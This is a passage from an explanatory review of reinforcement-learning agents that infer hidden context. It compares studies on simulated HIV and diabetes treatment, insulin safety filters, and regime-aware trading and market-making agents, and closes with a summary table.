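After that single episode, it had a better policy than any of four alternatives. One of these used a single model trained on all the same earlier patients but without w, so the variety of patients alone does not explain the difference.

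The main problem for a real patient would be the first episode, when the agent starts with a randomly initialised policy and learns the patient's context by trying treatments. Killian and colleagues did not measure harm in this episode. A doctor could manage the first course of treatment instead, because the method can estimate the context, w, from anyone's decisions. But the records would then cover only the patient's responses to the drugs the doctor chose.

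### Insulin for patients the agent has not met

More recent work on diabetes measures safety directly. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested eight algorithms designed to stay within safety limits. Each agent trained on one simulated patient in an age group and then treated nine others.

Seven of the algorithms kept the training patient's glucose in the target range of 3.9 to 10 mmol/L for 83% to 89% of the time. With new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%. Ten percentage points equal about 2.4 hours a day. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37% of the time, even with its training patient.

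The researchers then added a safety filter that infers each patient's context. Its predictor has learned several patterns of how glucose changes. It mixes them with weights w that it fits to the patient's recent data by minimising

‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

G contains the changes that each pattern predicts, y contains the changes that occurred, and the second term discourages extreme weights. Suppose one pattern predicts that a dose will lower glucose by 2 mmol/L and another predicts a fall of 4 mmol/L. If the patient's glucose falls by 3, an equal mixture of the two fits. The filter uses the fitted mixture to forecast the next two hours and discourages any dose that would bring glucose below 4.4 mmol/L, a little above the usual lower limit of 3.9.

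With one common algorithm, PPO-Lag, the filter raised time in range from 78% to 86% for patients with type 1 diabetes and from 79% to 93% for type 2 patients with pumps. For type 2 patients without pumps, time in range rose by about four points, but glucose levels swung more widely. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made results worse because it corrected high glucose too strongly, then recommended food to correct the resulting low, and the cycle repeated.

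The filter guarantees that a dose it allows leads to low glucose in at most 5% of cases, provided that its forecast is too high by more than the safety margin in at most 5% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that stress or an unannounced meal can invalidate the forecasts. The filter pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 3.3 and 4.4 mmol/L, because it tended to overreact there. In that range, which includes readings that are already too low, the patient depends on the original agent. Below 3.3, the filter blocks insulin and recommends sugar.

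The researchers deliberately trained the agent on one patient to simulate a shortage of data. As with Context+Skill, an important comparison is missing, in this case with an agent trained on several patients, which might have needed the filter less.

Some projects use data from real patients. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and Shi, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin and food to people who already use automated pumps. The system learns a separate glucose predictor from each patient's sensor readings. This avoids generalizing from one patient to another, but a new patient must first supply data, and the predictor may fail if the patient later falls ill in a new way. No published trial appears to have used a hidden-parameter agent, or a filter of the kind just described, to treat real patients.

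### Trading by market regime

Information about the market regime can help a trading agent decide whether to buy or sell. Suppose a share costs $101 and tends to return to a normal level, which is $102 in one regime and $100 in the other. An agent given the regime can buy in the first and sell in the second, for an expected profit of $1 in each case. If both regimes are equally likely, an agent given only the price has no reason to buy or sell.

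*Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) tested a similar problem in a simulated market. Over 500 test episodes, agents that received the true regime earned much more than agents that did not. This shows that the information can be valuable, but real traders don't have access to it.

Practical trading systems have to detect which type of market, or regime, they are in. *MacroHFT* (2024), an influential design for trading cryptocurrencies minute by minute, divided market data by trend and volatility and trained a separate agent for each regime. Another agent, which had a memory, combined their decisions. The system made more profit than earlier methods in its developers' tests. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) instead used a single agent and gave it a statistical model's estimate of the probability of each regime. Its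 simulated market included a 5% fall every 25 steps to represent rare disasters. Because an agent can prepare for such regular shocks, this is a weak test of how it would handle a real surprise.

For a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at all times and earns the difference between its two prices, the hidden context is the proportion of orders that come from buyers. If it fills 100 one-share orders and 80 are from buyers, it ends up owing 60 shares and loses money if the price rises. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026), the proportion of buyers changed at random between 20% and 80%, and the agent continually estimated it from the orders it saw. The first version of the agent still built up risky positions when the proportion kept switching. It apparently needed practice in using its estimate, so the researchers trained another version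 on switching order flow.

An agent needs time to detect a new market regime, and the delay can cancel the benefit of switching strategies. Suppose a regime lasts 60 days and the agent takes 20 days to recognise it. If the wrong strategy loses 0.2% a day and the right one earns 0.1%, the agent loses 4% in the first 20 days and gains 4% in the remaining 40. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that systems that switch between strategies depend critically on the quality of the switching signal. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) reports that standard algorithms are slow to abandon a strategy that did well early on, even after it becomes harmful.

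A more serious problem is that the labels come from past data. Twenty years of daily prices contain about 5,000 days but perhaps only a few major regime changes. A detector with three labels, such as rising, volatile and falling, must divide all its confidence among those three. In 2022, it would have correctly labelled the share market as falling, but an agent trained on earlier falls would then have moved into bonds, which were also falling.

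A backtest also omits the cost of moving the market when the agent switches, because recorded prices do not react to its orders. Under the rule of thumb given earlier, an order for 10% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.3% when daily volatility is 1%, and by about 1.3% when it is 4%. An agent that changes its whole portfolio when it detects a crisis therefore makes its largest trades when trading is most expensive.

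Trading firms may use regime-aware agents privately, but no published results from live trading appear to compare them with agents that ignore the regime.

### The studies side by side

The comparisons in *Alpamayo-R1* and by Killian and colleagues are the most informative about the value of a context signal, because each tested an alternative that learned from the same data without the signal. In the diabetes study, the filter added a forecast as well as a context, so its benefit does not come from the context alone.

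| Study | Context | What was new in the tests | Compared with | Safety measure | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AD-MPCC* | Tyre grip, inferred | Changes in road surface | Three less adaptive controllers | Crashes | Simulated lap |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Written reason, inferred | Regions | Path-only model | Leaving the road, close encounters | Simulator built from recorded drives |
| Killian and colleagues | Patient's physiology, inferred after one episode | Patients | Four other learning methods | None | Simulated HIV patients |
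| *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Patient's physiology, inferred | Patients | No filter, and a filter with fixed rules | Time in range, risk of high or low glucose | Simulated diabetes patients |
| *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* | Market regime, given in one version | Price sequences from the same market | Agent without the regime | Average of the worst 10% of results | Simulated market |
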